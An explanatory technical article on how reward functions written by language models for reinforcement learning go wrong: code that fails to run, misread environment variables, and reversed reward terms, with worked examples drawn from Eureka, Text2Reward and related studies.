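# How reward functions written by language models go wrong, and how the faults are caught

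## How a language model writes a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and after every step a second program, the reward function, returns a number. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total of these numbers. Engineers have mostly written reward functions by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal.

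Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to write reward functions. The model receives a description of the task and environment and returns a reward function as code. Two early systems built on GPT-4 showed that this could work. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported results similar to or better than those from expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Both figures are for whole systems, and a single piece of generated reward code is much less dependable.

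### Agent, return and shaping on a small grid

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses DoorKey-8×8 as one of its test tasks for studying generated rewards. In this task, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. At each step it sees a small patch of the grid and picks one of seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward or picking something up. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action based on what it sees. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

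Suppose the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the value in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a goal 40 steps away contributes 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 to the return and a goal 100 steps away contributes about 0.37, so shorter routes score higher. Xie and colleagues trained some robot-arm policies with γ = 0.85, at which a reward 40 steps away contributes only about 0.0015.

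A sparse reward is one that arrives only when the agent completes the task. It is easy to write correctly but hard for an agent to learn from. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and almost never finds the key, the door and the goal in that order, so it gets a long run of zeros that don't show which actions helped. After 3,000 training episodes on the sparse reward alone, Wang and colleagues' agents solved DoorKey-8×8 in 2.3% of attempts.

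Shaping is the usual remedy: the designer adds intermediate rewards, say 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. With shaping written by a person, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 100%. With shaping from one request to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 it averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across ten runs. A spread that wide around that mean implies that some of the generated functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Shaping can also do harm. On LavaGap, a grid where the agent must get past lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with the one-request kind. (One restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but nothing forces generated code into that form.)

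All these percentages measure task completion, not shaped reward, because a higher return on a shaped reward doesn't necessarily mean better performance at the task. Doubling every weight in the reward doubles the return without changing the best behaviour, and adding a badly chosen term may raise the return while the door stays locked. Comparing two reward functions therefore requires a task metric that is separate from both.

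### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues put this formally, adapting a definition that Singh and colleagues published in 2010. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M = (S, A, T): the possible states, the possible actions, and the transition function that gives the next state;
- a space 𝓡 of candidate reward functions;
- a learning algorithm 𝒜_M, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained to maximise R in that world;
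- a fitness function F, which takes a policy and returns one number. This is the task metric.

The designer wants to find the R that maximizes F(𝒜_M(R)). Ma and colleagues call the version for language models reward generation. In it, every part of the problem exists as code, and the model gets a string l that states the task and must output the code of R.

That expression shows much of the difficulty. F takes a policy as its input, so evaluating a reward function requires training an agent with it and then measuring what the agent does. The expression also includes the learning algorithm. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change, so a reward function is only good relative to a particular way of training.

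F can also fail to measure what people want. For a simulated humanoid told to run as fast as possible, F was the distance gained at each step. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the gait in plain words and let GPT-4 revise the reward accordingly. The new runner was a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both runners preferred it. In a similar example from Xie and colleagues, a robot can open a cabinet door by the handle or by prying at the edge, and a metric that only checks whether the door is open gives both methods the full score.

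### One generation, from sentence to trained policy

The cabinet is also one of Eureka's tasks and a convenient example to follow from start to finish. The task sentence is "To open the cabinet door". The task metric is 1 if the variable `cabinet_pos` exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise.

The language model first gets general instructions to write a function that uses the environment's variables and helps the agent learn the task. The instructions begin "You are a reward engineer trying to write reward functions", and they have hardly changed since 2023. *RF-Agent* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026), which each describe a system for generating rewards, print nearly the same wording.

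Next, the model needs a description of the environment so that it can use the right variable names. Eureka supplies the simulator's source code, which a script cuts down to the part that computes the agent's observations. This shortens the text and hides the simulator's internals. The excerpt also omits any existing reward code. Text2Reward supplies a list of Python classes prepared by an expert, such as a robot with a gripper and joint positions, or an object with a position and a velocity. A short comment on each attribute gives its meaning or units. Supplying source code requires no manual work, but the model must infer what each variable means, whereas the class list explains it.

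The model then returns code. Eureka's instructions require the code to output the total reward and a dictionary of the separate reward terms, and to use only input variables that the environment defines. Otherwise, the model may write any expression. In an earlier system, Language to Rewards, the model could only choose reward pieces that people had already written and set their parameters. In Ma and colleagues' tests, that system did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with robot hands. Free-form code made the difference, but it also leaves much more room for mistakes.

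Training comes next, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions led to a better return than expected, and makes those actions more likely, while limiting how far the policy can shift in one update. Training is the slow part of the process, and took Xie and colleagues between half an hour and ten hours per policy on one of their robot benchmarks.

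In the last step, Ma and colleagues scored each final reward function by training five policies with it, taking the best task-metric value among ten checkpoints of each training run, and averaging the five values. Taking the best checkpoint is slightly generous, since a policy that learned to open the door and later lost the skill still gets credit, but the human-written rewards had the same advantage. The PPO settings had also been tuned to suit the human-written rewards.

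Once the policy is trained, the reward function is no longer used. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that such a system ships the policy's trained weights. A fault in the reward code therefore reaches the robot only through the behaviour it produced in training, and it is harder to recognise there than in the code.

The process above is single-shot generation, in which one request produces one function, which is used to train one policy. Most published systems put this process inside a search. Eureka samples 16 functions, trains a policy with each, and returns the best function to the model with a text summary of its training statistics (reward reflection) as the basis for the next 16. Five rounds, repeated in five independent runs, produce 400 reward functions per task. Two rounds of 16 gave better results than 32 first attempts, so sampling alone does not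 account for the gains. *RF-Agent* arranges its attempts as a tree search instead. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods which treat a task as a whole often need human feedback or extensive search, and it splits the task into short subtasks. A search can discard a bad function only after a policy has been trained with it, and only if the task metric exposes the fault.

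### The parts of a reward function

Here is a small reward function for the cabinet task, written by hand for illustration in the style that these systems produce.

```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, handle_pos, cabinet_pos, actions):
    distance = torch.norm(hand_pos - handle_pos, dim=-1)   # metres

    reach  = 0.5 * torch.exp(-5.0 * distance)              # distance term
    opened = 10.0 * (cabinet_pos > 0.39).float()           # bonus
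    effort = -0.01 * torch.sum(actions ** 2, dim=-1)       # penalty

    total = reach + opened + effort
    return total, {"reach": reach, "opened": opened, "effort": effort}
```

The reward function has three terms. The numbers in front of them (0.5, 10.0 and 0.01) are weights that set how much each term counts relative to the others.

The functional form is the shape of the curve that turns a measurement into a reward. In `reach` it is a decaying exponential, which gives 0.5 when the hand is on the handle, about 0.30 at 10 centimetres, about 0.07 at 40 centimetres and almost nothing at a metre. A straight line, minus 0.5 times the distance, would also reward approach, but its slope would be the same everywhere and it would have no lower limit. The constant 5.0 controls how quickly the exponential falls off. Such a constant is called a temperature in Eureka's prompts.

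`opened` is a bonus, a fixed amount that the agent receives while a condition holds. `effort` is a penalty, a negative term that here discourages large motor commands. If each of the robot's nine action values lies between −1 and 1, the penalty never exceeds 0.09 per step.

Real generated code has the same parts. In work by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for lifting a cube. The function subtracts 0.4 times the distance from gripper to cube, 0.4 times the error in height, and 0.01 times the size of the action. It adds 0.2 for a successful grasp, and a small bonus that grows with height once the cube is above its target.

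### Three questions to ask of generated reward code

A reward function needs different kinds of checks to establish whether the code runs, whether it expresses what the designer meant, and whether maximising it produces what the designer meant. A function that passes one check can still fail the next.

If the cabinet function used a name that the simulator does not define in place of `handle_pos`, the program would stop with an error. Faults like this are the easiest to find because the interpreter reports them, and the model can usually repair them when it is given the error message (execution feedback). Xie and colleagues used this method to reduce their error rate from 10% to near zero.

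If the name is restored but the minus sign inside the exponential is deleted, the code runs and returns a number of the right type, but it rewards the robot for keeping away from the cabinet. At one metre, `reach` is now about 74 per step, compared with 10 for an open door. An interpreter can't detect this fault because the designer's intention isn't in the program. Finding it takes a reader who knows what the term was for, or a test that compares the reward in a good state with the reward in a bad one.

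The third question is harder because the answer may depend on things outside the function. With the code exactly as printed, each line matches its comment. If the simulator ends the episode as soon as the door counts as open, opening the door gives a reward of about 10.5 only once. Resting a hand on the handle gives 0.5 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted total passes 10.5 after 24 steps and approaches 50 if the episode is long enough. The best policy under this reward is then to hold the handle and leave the door shut. If the episode continues after the door opens, the open door gives 10.5 at every step, and opening it becomes the better choice. Even then, training may fail because the function gives no reward for pulling the door partway open, and the agent may never come across the bonus.

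Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reward function for a robot that had to stack one cube on another and let go. The function ran, and its test for success correctly required that the gripper no longer hold the cube. The trained robot placed the cube on the other one but kept holding it. The function gave a reward of 5 per step for success, but it already gave nearly 3 per step for being near the cube, grasping it and having it in place. Letting go reduced that by up to 2 unless the cube was already at rest on its target.

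A reward function can fail one of these questions and still pass a later one. In one door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the final stage of the expert's reward, which was holding the door steady. That omission is a fault by the second question, but the policy learned faster than it did under the expert's reward and finished the task in a slightly different way.

Newer models have moved the difficulty from the first question to the other two, at least on small, well-documented tasks. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a complete description of the grid environment's variables and actions. Every function that reached evaluation passed the syntax and interface checks, partly because the pipeline rejected invalid code and asked again. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 attempts rejected during later revisions. Although the first functions had all passed the same checks,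 their average success ranged from 52.1% to 99.5% depending on the model and the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first functions averaged 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8 and 62.7% on KeyCorridor, another grid task.

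## Code that fails to run or misreads the environment

Some faults in generated reward code stop the program with an error message. The code may contain a syntax error, combine arrays whose shapes don't match, read an attribute that the simulator doesn't have, or call a function from the wrong package. Other faults produce no error message because the code misinterprets a variable or action number that does exist. The program runs normally but returns a reward that measures something other than what the designer wanted.

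When reward code fails with an error, fixing it usually takes one more request to the model. A fault that raises no error, such as misreading the environment, can waste a whole training run, and published error counts mostly leave out such faults.

### How often the code fails to run

Xie and colleagues examined by hand 200 reward functions that GPT-4 had written for ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. GPT-4 wrote ten functions for each of ten tasks in each of two prompting modes. The zero-shot prompt contained the task and the list of Python classes, and the few-shot prompt added one verified reward function for a similar task. Neither mode gave GPT-4 error messages, so the counts describe first drafts.

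| Outcome | What it means | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class attribute misuse | The code reads an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Attribute hallucination | The code reads an attribute that no class has | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax or shape error | The grammar is wrong or the arrays don't fit together | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong package | The code imports a function from the wrong place | 1% | 1% |
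| Correct | The code runs without an error | 87% | 90% |

Most of the failures come from wrong names. In the class list, a cube is a `RigidObject`, which has a pose and a velocity. A cabinet handle is a `LinkObject`, which also has a joint position called `qpos`. The most common error in the table is using a real property on an object that doesn't have it, such as reading `qpos` from a cube. GPT-4 rarely wrote invalid Python and more often mixed up which object had which property. Results with and without the solved example differed by only three points, which could easily be chance with 100 samples each.

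A later comparison found far higher error rates for the same system. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented a system called CARD and measured how often its code and that of three earlier systems failed to execute. They used a newer version of GPT-4 and twelve tasks, six from ManiSkill2 and six from Meta-World, another robot-arm benchmark.

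| System | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2% | 11% | 6% |
| CARD | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| Eureka | 24% | 10% | 17% |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 47% | 48% |

Language to Rewards fails least because its model writes the least code. The model only sets coefficients for ready-made reward terms, so it has few names to get wrong. But relying on these terms also limits what the system can express. When Xie and colleagues adapted its prompt to ManiSkill2, it worked on only two tasks, partly because the terms treat an object as a single point and can't describe a surface such as a chair's.

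The 47% error rate for Text2Reward on ManiSkill2 is hard to reconcile with the 13% from the hand count. The model version had changed, and Sun and colleagues also required stricter output, with a dictionary of reward terms alongside the total. They report that the faulty code often used undefined variables or departed from the required template. Code that breaks one pipeline's template may be acceptable in another, so an execution error rate depends on the prompt and the pipeline's rules as well as the model.

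CARD's lead over Eureka is also less firm than the table suggests. CARD needs three working functions per task, a first version and two revisions. Its per-task error rates are all 0%, 25%, 40% or 57%, which are the rates expected if zero, one, two or four attempts failed before three succeeded. If so, its 12% error rate comes from only eight failed attempts, four of them on one drawer-opening task.

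### Repairing the code

Execution feedback treats a loud fault the way a programmer would. The details vary between systems, but the loop looks like this:

1. The pipeline cuts the function out of the model's reply, which usually contains explanation as well as code.
2. It loads the function into a sandbox, a restricted space in which the code can reach only approved operations.
3. It calls the function on dummy inputs, which are made-up values with the right types and shapes.
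4. If Python raises an error, the pipeline captures the traceback, the message that gives the type of error and the line where it occurred.
5. It sends the traceback to the model, asks for a corrected function and starts again at step 1.

Wang and colleagues allowed up to three retries and limited the code to a short list of operations, such as `abs`, `min`, `max`, `len` and those in the `math` module. Xie and colleagues kept retrying until the code ran, which accounts for their near-zero error rate.

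Suppose the reward function for lifting a cube contains the line `height = self.cubeA.qpos`. The test call fails with the message "'RigidObject' object has no attribute 'qpos'". A good repair replaces `qpos` with `pose.p[2]`, the cube's vertical coordinate. The model could instead delete the line and the reward term that depends on it, and the function would still pass the next test but no longer reward lifting.

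Sun and colleagues avoided execution feedback because a model that tries to fix an error may also change the reward's logic. Their system, CARD, instead discards the failed function and repeats the original request, up to ten times. The model doesn't see the error when it writes a new draft, so it may repeat the mistake. The concern about repairs is plausible, but their experiments don't compare repaired functions with regenerated ones, so it remains unclear how often a repair damages a reward.

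A test on dummy inputs also misses errors in code that those inputs don't reach. Generated functions often contain stages, such as a block that runs only after the robot has grasped the cube. If the test state has no grasp, Python never executes that block, and a reference to a nonexistent attribute inside it goes unnoticed until a robot first grasps the cube during training. Calling the function on several states, including a grasp and a finished task, catches more of these errors and takes almost no extra time.

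### Drawing sixteen functions instead

Eureka relies on numbers. Ma and colleagues request 16 functions at once and need only one that runs to keep the search going. If each function fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the probability that all 16 fail is

P(all fail) = p¹⁶

At the 13% error rate from the zero-shot hand count, the chance that all 16 functions in a batch fail to run is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. At 48%, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, or one batch in 126,000. Even if a model's code fails half the time, a batch will almost always contain a function that runs. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the first batch contained at least one executable function in every environment.

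The formula gives misleading answers when p is an average over tasks. Text2Reward's 48% covers rates from 25% on one cabinet task to 88% on Door Unlock, where 14 of 16 functions failed. At that rate p¹⁶ is 0.12, so about one batch in eight would contain no working function. With five separate runs, as in Eureka's experiments, the chance that at least one run starts with an empty batch is 47%. CARD's ten redraws would fare no better, since all ten would fail about 26% of the time. (Eureka's own error rate on Door Unlock was 32%, at which an empty batch is vanishingly rare.)

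The 16 replies are independent only for a fixed prompt. Each is a separate random draw, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But if the prompt leaves out the name of an important variable, p is high for all 16, and taking more samples from the same prompt doesn't lower it.

Sampling also uses more tokens than repair. Sun and colleagues measured an average of about 663,000 tokens per task for Eureka and 14,000 for CARD. Most of the difference comes from Eureka's search for better rewards, which also protects against broken code. At a 48% error rate, the search would still have around eight functions to compare in each batch, but at 88% it would have only two.

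### Real names with the wrong meaning

None of these methods responds to a fault that raises no error. A real case appears in the function that GPT-4 wrote for lifting a cube by 0.2 metres, one of the examples that Xie and colleagues published. The relevant lines are:

```python
lift_amount = cube_pos[2] - self.goal_height
reward_lift = -weight_lift * np.abs(lift_amount)
```

Here `cube_pos[2]` is the height of the cube's centre. The cube is 0.04 metres tall, so its centre starts 0.02 metres above the table. A lift of 0.20 metres raises the centre to 0.22 metres, the height the expert's function requires for success. GPT-4's function compares the centre's height with 0.20 metres.

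The weight on the height error is 0.4, and the function adds 0.1 times any height above 0.20. At 0.20 the two terms sum to zero. At 0.22 they sum to −0.008 + 0.002 = −0.006. The reward is therefore highest when the cube is 2 centimetres short of the target, and the function has no success bonus to offset this. The difference is small enough that a slightly imprecise policy may still pass the test, but better optimisation moves the policy away from success. GPT-4's few-shot version of the same function includes the missing 0.02.

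Mistakes with array shapes can also go unnoticed. The cabinet function in the previous section computes the distance from hand to handle with `torch.norm(hand_pos - handle_pos, dim=-1)`. Simulators often run thousands of robots in parallel, and `dim=-1` makes PyTorch calculate one distance for each robot. Without it, PyTorch treats all the coordinates as one long vector and returns one number. PyTorch then applies that number to every robot when it adds up the terms, so the total has the expected shape and no error occurs.

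If 4,096 robots each hold their hand half a metre from the handle, the single distance calculated across all of them is 0.5 × √4096 = 32 metres. The `reach` term should be about 0.04 but is effectively zero for every robot. A test with one robot returns the correct 0.04, because the combined distance is then the same as that robot's own distance. A test with two robots at different distances exposes the fault if it checks that `reach` contains two values.

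When a model invents a name that the environment doesn't define, the code may still run without an error, depending on how it looks the name up. Reading a nonexistent attribute from an object raises an error. But many environments pass information to the reward function in a dictionary, and models tend to read dictionaries with a fallback value. For example, `info.get("door_open", False)` is valid whether or not the environment supplies `door_open`. If it doesn't, the expression returns `False` at every step and the agent never receives the bonus for opening the door.

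### Action numbers in MiniGrid

Wang and colleagues found faults of this kind in the grid tasks, which come from MiniGrid, a collection of small environments. The agent has seven numbered actions: 0 turns left, 1 turns right, 2 moves forward, 3 picks up, 4 drops, 5 toggles (which opens a door) and 6 signals that the agent is done. In the first experiments, the prompt contained only a compact summary of the interface. Some generated functions mistook the action numbers for directions of movement, and some read fields of the `info` dictionary that the documentation didn't list.

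The confusion is easy to understand. In many grid games, four numbers stand for right, down, left and up. MiniGrid uses that scheme as well, but for the direction in which the agent faces, where 0 is right and 3 is up. The same small numbers therefore have two meanings in one environment. A model that assumes the wrong one might write this (an invented example):

```python
if action == 0:              # moved right, towards the door
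    shaped_reward += 0.02
```

The agent then earns 0.02 each time it turns left, so it can collect reward by spinning on the spot. The code runs without an error because 0 is a valid action, and a test on dummy inputs returns a plausible 0.02. Finding the mistake requires someone who knows the numbering, or a second model that reviews the code, such as the critic in Auto MC-Reward, a reward-writing system for Minecraft.

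Wang and colleagues identified these faults by reading a selection of functions and don't report how often they occurred. To address the faults, they expanded the prompt to specify all seven actions, the codes for objects, colours and door states in the agent's view, and every field that `info` was guaranteed to contain. They also stated that actions 0 and 1 are rotations and told the model not to import packages or use undocumented fields.

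With this prompt, the observed interface faults disappeared from the functions that reached evaluation. The interface check mentioned earlier, a lint (an automatic check of source code), found no undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in them. Such a check can reject `action == 9` but not the snippet above, which contains nothing invalid. The prompt addresses the snippet's mistake directly, so that mistake has probably become rarer, but the lint result alone doesn't rule it out.

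Success rates were also higher with the full prompt. Policies trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's first reward functions solved DoorKey-8×8 in 79.2% of attempts, compared with 58.3% under the compact prompt, and KeyCorridor in 52.1%, compared with 31.2%. The full prompt also included general advice on reward design, such as rewarding each milestone only once, so the gain can't be attributed to the interface description alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only ten runs and the standard deviations with the full prompt exceed 40 percentage points.

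More description doesn't always help, either. One field, `event_text`, describes events in words, and generated code searches it for phrases such as "opened door". If the event is worded differently, the search fails without an error and the agent never gets the bonus. In a test of their refinement procedure, Wang and colleagues removed this field from both the prompt and the environment, with five runs per condition. Success on DoorKey-8×8 fell by 2.2 points, while on KeyCorridor it rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. They suspect that the event descriptions led the model to write overly specific checks. The rise may be partly chance, since the two conditions used separately generated functions and results on KeyCorridor vary greatly.

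### Rejections with current models

The full prompt didn't put an end to loud faults. In the same comparison the validator accepted 80 functions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76 from Claude Opus 5 without rejecting any. DeepSeek V4 Pro also had 80 functions accepted, but its 29 rejected revisions made up about 27% of all its attempts. The prompt for a revision also contained the previous function and its training results. Wang and colleagues give the reasons:

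| Reason for rejection | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The pipeline could not extract a function from the reply | 14 |
| The code imported a package, which the prompt had forbidden | 11 |
| The function returned the wrong kind of result | 3 |
| The code used `np`, the usual short name for NumPy, without defining it | 1 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the pipeline's rules about format and permitted tools, and none of its errors involved keys, doors or the layout of the grid. Some of those rules are specific to this pipeline. Text2Reward encourages the use of NumPy, so a function that this sandbox rejects for importing NumPy could have passed there. In the hand count from 2023, the largest group of errors was wrong attribute names, which are mistakes about the environment rather than about format or tools. The two studies differ in task, prompt and model, so this difference in errors doesn't establish a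 trend.

Reward code still fails in less tidy environments. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for teaching two simulated bodies to move forward: a two-dimensional runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. In one experiment, the model wrote three candidate functions per run, and the pipeline kept the best. Only five of the ten planned runs on HalfCheetah and four of the ten on Hopper produced results, because of validation failures.

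### Faults that a clean run does not reveal

A successful test call shows that the code returned a number for the inputs it received, but not that every reward term was implemented. In Sun and colleagues' example for Door Unlock, the first function listed an `orientation_reward` that the model had never implemented. The function passed the execution test and went through a full round of training. The model removed the empty term only in the next revision, after receiving the training results.

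A term can also do what its comment describes and still work against the task. Xie and colleagues published a zero-shot function by GPT-4 for opening a cabinet door. It gives the robot 1.0 for every step in which the handle is still, even before the door is open. The robot must leave the door at rest once it is open, and the expert's function rewards stillness only from that point. Another term in GPT-4's function gives 0.4 for each radian the door has turned, and smaller terms penalise distance and large motor commands. With the door shut, the target one radian away, the motors at rest and the hand half a metre from the handle, GPT-4's function returns 0.4, which doesn't look suspicious.

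Whether the robot should open the door under this reward depends on how fast it can do so. Suppose the door turns by one radian, the smaller terms don't change, and γ is 0.95, the setting used for this task. If opening takes five steps, the robot gives up about 4.5 in stillness reward and gains about 7 from the new door position. If it takes ten steps, the robot gives up 8 and gains about 6, so it does better to leave the door shut. A robot might also keep the stillness reward by pulling so slowly that the simulator still counts the handle as stationary. Xie and colleagues show a robot opening the cabinet after training on a zero-shot reward, so the task was learnable in at least one case. The test call returns 0.4 in all of these cases.

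## Terms that point the wrong way

A reward term can run without an error, read the right variable and still reward the opposite of what its name suggests. A penalty may shrink as the behaviour gets worse, or a "distance reward" may grow as the hand moves away from its target. These faults are easy to miss because reward code contains many operations that reverse a term's direction, and a reader has to keep track of all of them.

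Suppose x is the distance from a hand to a handle. The expressions −x, exp(−x) and 1 − x all fall as x rises, so each reverses the direction once. Two reversals cancel, so −exp(−x) rises with x. The path from x to the total reward needs an odd number of reversals if the agent should reduce x, and an even number if it should increase x.

The faults below were found by reading GPT-4-written code published in research papers. They are not findings of those papers.

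### A spin penalty that fades with speed

To illustrate how Eureka revises a reward, Ma and colleagues print a function for a simulated five-fingered hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. The old and new lines appear together. Judging by their order and labels, the early version had a rotation term and a distance term. The revision changed a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, rewrote the distance term and added a penalty for spinning.

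The early distance term adds the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip, so the reward rises as the hand moves away. The term is 0.3 per step when the nearest fingertip is 30 centimetres away and only 0.1 at 10 centimetres. The revised term is 0.3 × exp(−10 × distance), which gives about 0.015 at 30 centimetres and 0.11 at 10. Ma and colleagues label this a change of functional form, but it also corrects the term's direction. The original fault was probably mild, because the rotation term added up to 1 and a hand can't turn an object without touching it.

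With the spin penalty, the revision introduced a fault. If ω is the object's rotation speed in radians per second, the function subtracts

0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) when ω > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Just above the threshold the penalty is about 0.2, but it falls to 0.016 at ω = 1 and about 0.0001 at ω = 2. The exponential being subtracted shrinks as ω grows, so an object that is already spinning too fast is penalized less if it spins faster. Subtracting 0.2 × (1 − exp(−5(ω − 0.5))) instead would work as intended, with a penalty of 0 at the threshold, 0.18 at ω = 1 and nearly 0.2 at ω = 2.

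A likely cause is that GPT-4 reused the decaying exponential from distance terms. Eureka's prompt also recommends `torch.exp` for keeping terms within a fixed range. GPT-4 did write the correct form when Ma and colleagues had it revise a human-written reward for pouring from a kettle. It subtracted terms of the form 1 − exp(−0.1 × distance), which grow as the hands move away from the handles.

The spin penalty also appears outside the illustration, in an unmodified Eureka output for the same hand, with a threshold of 5 and a weight of 1. There, the penalty is about 1 just above the threshold but falls to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5. Even so, the task metric, which counts consecutive target orientations reached, rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added the penalty.

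The rise doesn't show that the penalty helped. Eureka scored each intermediate reward with a single training run, so the difference could be chance. The penalty may also have had little effect, because it is large only in a narrow band of speeds. It does work as intended for a policy that keeps the object's speed just below the threshold, since a small increase then brings a sudden penalty. Speed may also be useful in this task, because a hand that turns the object faster has time to reach more targets. In that case, a correct penalty might have scored worse.

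### One orientation, two quaternions

The rotation term in the same function has a subtler problem. Simulators often store an orientation as a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a rotation by an angle θ about an axis (a₁, a₂, a₃) of length 1, the quaternion is

q = (a₁ sin(θ/2), a₂ sin(θ/2), a₃ sin(θ/2), cos(θ/2)).

Adding a full turn to θ doesn't change the object's orientation. But it adds half a turn to θ/2, which changes the sign of all four numbers. So q and −q describe the same orientation.

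GPT-4's function computes d, the dot product of the object's quaternion and the goal's. This is cos(θ/2) or −cos(θ/2), where θ is now the angle between the two orientations and the sign depends on which quaternions the simulator uses. The function returns exp(−20 × |d − 1|/2), which is 1 when d = 1 but almost 0 when d = −1, although the object is in the goal orientation in both cases.

Another published Eureka reward for this hand handles d differently. It takes the smaller of d and 1 − d, treats the result as a distance and computes exp(−0.5 × distance). A comment in the code claims that the distance lies between 0 and 1, but it actually ranges from −1 to 0.5. The table compares the two rotation terms:

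| Object's orientation | d | First function (constant 20) | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal, same sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° away | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 120° away | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.78 |
| 180° away | 0 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| At the goal, opposite sign | −1 | 0.000000002 | 1.65 |

When an object is at the goal orientation but its quaternion has the opposite sign to the goal's, the first function rewards it less than an object 180° away. How much harm this does depends on how the simulator chooses signs. If the quaternion changes smoothly as the object turns, the hand can still reach d = 1, but it has to turn the object the long way round and the learning signal is weak. The ambiguity didn't prevent learning, since the unmodified output scored 9.29 with this rotation term alone.

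The second function gives its highest reward at d = −1, where the object's quaternion is the negative of the goal's. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so the object is correctly turned there, as it is at the lower peak at d = 1. GPT-4 mistook a measure of similarity for a distance, but the mistake was largely offset because both peaks reward the correct orientation.

Human-written code in the same benchmark avoids the ambiguity. For a task in which two hands throw and catch an object, the expert's reward calculates the rotation between the two orientations as a quaternion, takes the length of its first three components and converts that length to an angle. The length is the same for q and −q. Replacing d with |d| would have removed the ambiguity from GPT-4's functions too.

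### A reward for fingers out of reach

The second function also has a distance term that gives its maximum value to any fingertip more than 10 centimetres from the object's centre. It averages exp(−10 × distance × close) over the five fingertips, where `close` is 1 if a fingertip is within 10 centimetres of the centre and 0 otherwise. When `close` is 0, the exponent is zero and the exponential equals 1. A fingertip at 9 centimetres gets 0.41 and one at 11 centimetres gets 1.

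A penalty of 0.5 applies when any fingertip is out of range, but it doesn't fully offset the mistake. The function multiplies the rotation and distance terms, then subtracts the penalty. With a rotation term of 1, the reward is 0.41 when all five fingertips are at 9 centimetres and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when they are all at 11 centimetres. Moving them out of range from 9 centimetres therefore increases the reward. At 5 centimetres the reward is 0.61, so moving them out of range from there lowers it.

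This reward scored 1.45 on a scale where the sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. Its correlation with the human reward across the training steps was −0.26. Ma and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover new design principles that run counter to human intuition. But in this function, some of what looks counterintuitive is faulty arithmetic that didn't stop the policy from learning.

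Negative correlation isn't a reliable sign of a reversed term either. For the cabinet task, Ma and colleagues print a reward with a correlation of −0.30 whose three terms all point the right way. One increases as the gripper approaches the handle, another as the fingers close in on it, and the third as the drawer opens. That reward scored 11.98 on the same scale.

### Two reversals that cancel in Push Chair

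Correct code can look wrong for the same reason that wrong code looks correct. Xie and colleagues published a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a two-armed robot that must push a swivel chair to a marked spot. One term should reward the chair for moving towards the target:

```python
disp_chair_to_target = self.chair.pose.p[:2] - self.target_xy
# points from the target to the chair
chair_vel_dir = sdist.cosine(chair_vel[:2], disp_chair_to_target)
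# cosine distance: 1 minus the cosine
reward_vel = (chair_vel_dir - 1) * chair_vel_norm
```

The comments are added here. Despite its name, the first variable points away from the target. If the chair is at 3 on a line and the target is at 5, the displacement is 3 − 5 = −2, although the chair needs to move in the positive direction. The second line is also easy to misread, because SciPy's `cosine` function returns the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones.

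When the chair moves straight towards the target, its velocity is opposite to the displacement, so `chair_vel_dir` is 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 1, so `reward_vel` equals the chair's speed. When the chair moves straight away, `chair_vel_dir` is 0 and `reward_vel` is minus the speed. The two reversals cancel, so `reward_vel` is the chair's speed towards the target.

The function then adds 2 × (1 − exp(−`reward_vel`)), with a lower limit of −2. This expression contains two more minus signs, which also cancel. A reviewer who noticed only the misnamed displacement might "correct" it to the target's position minus the chair's. The table gives the result for a chair moving at half a metre per second:

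| Chair's motion | Reward as written | Reward after the "correction" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the target | +0.79 | −1.30 |
| Sideways | 0 | 0 |
| Away from the target | −1.30 | +0.79 |

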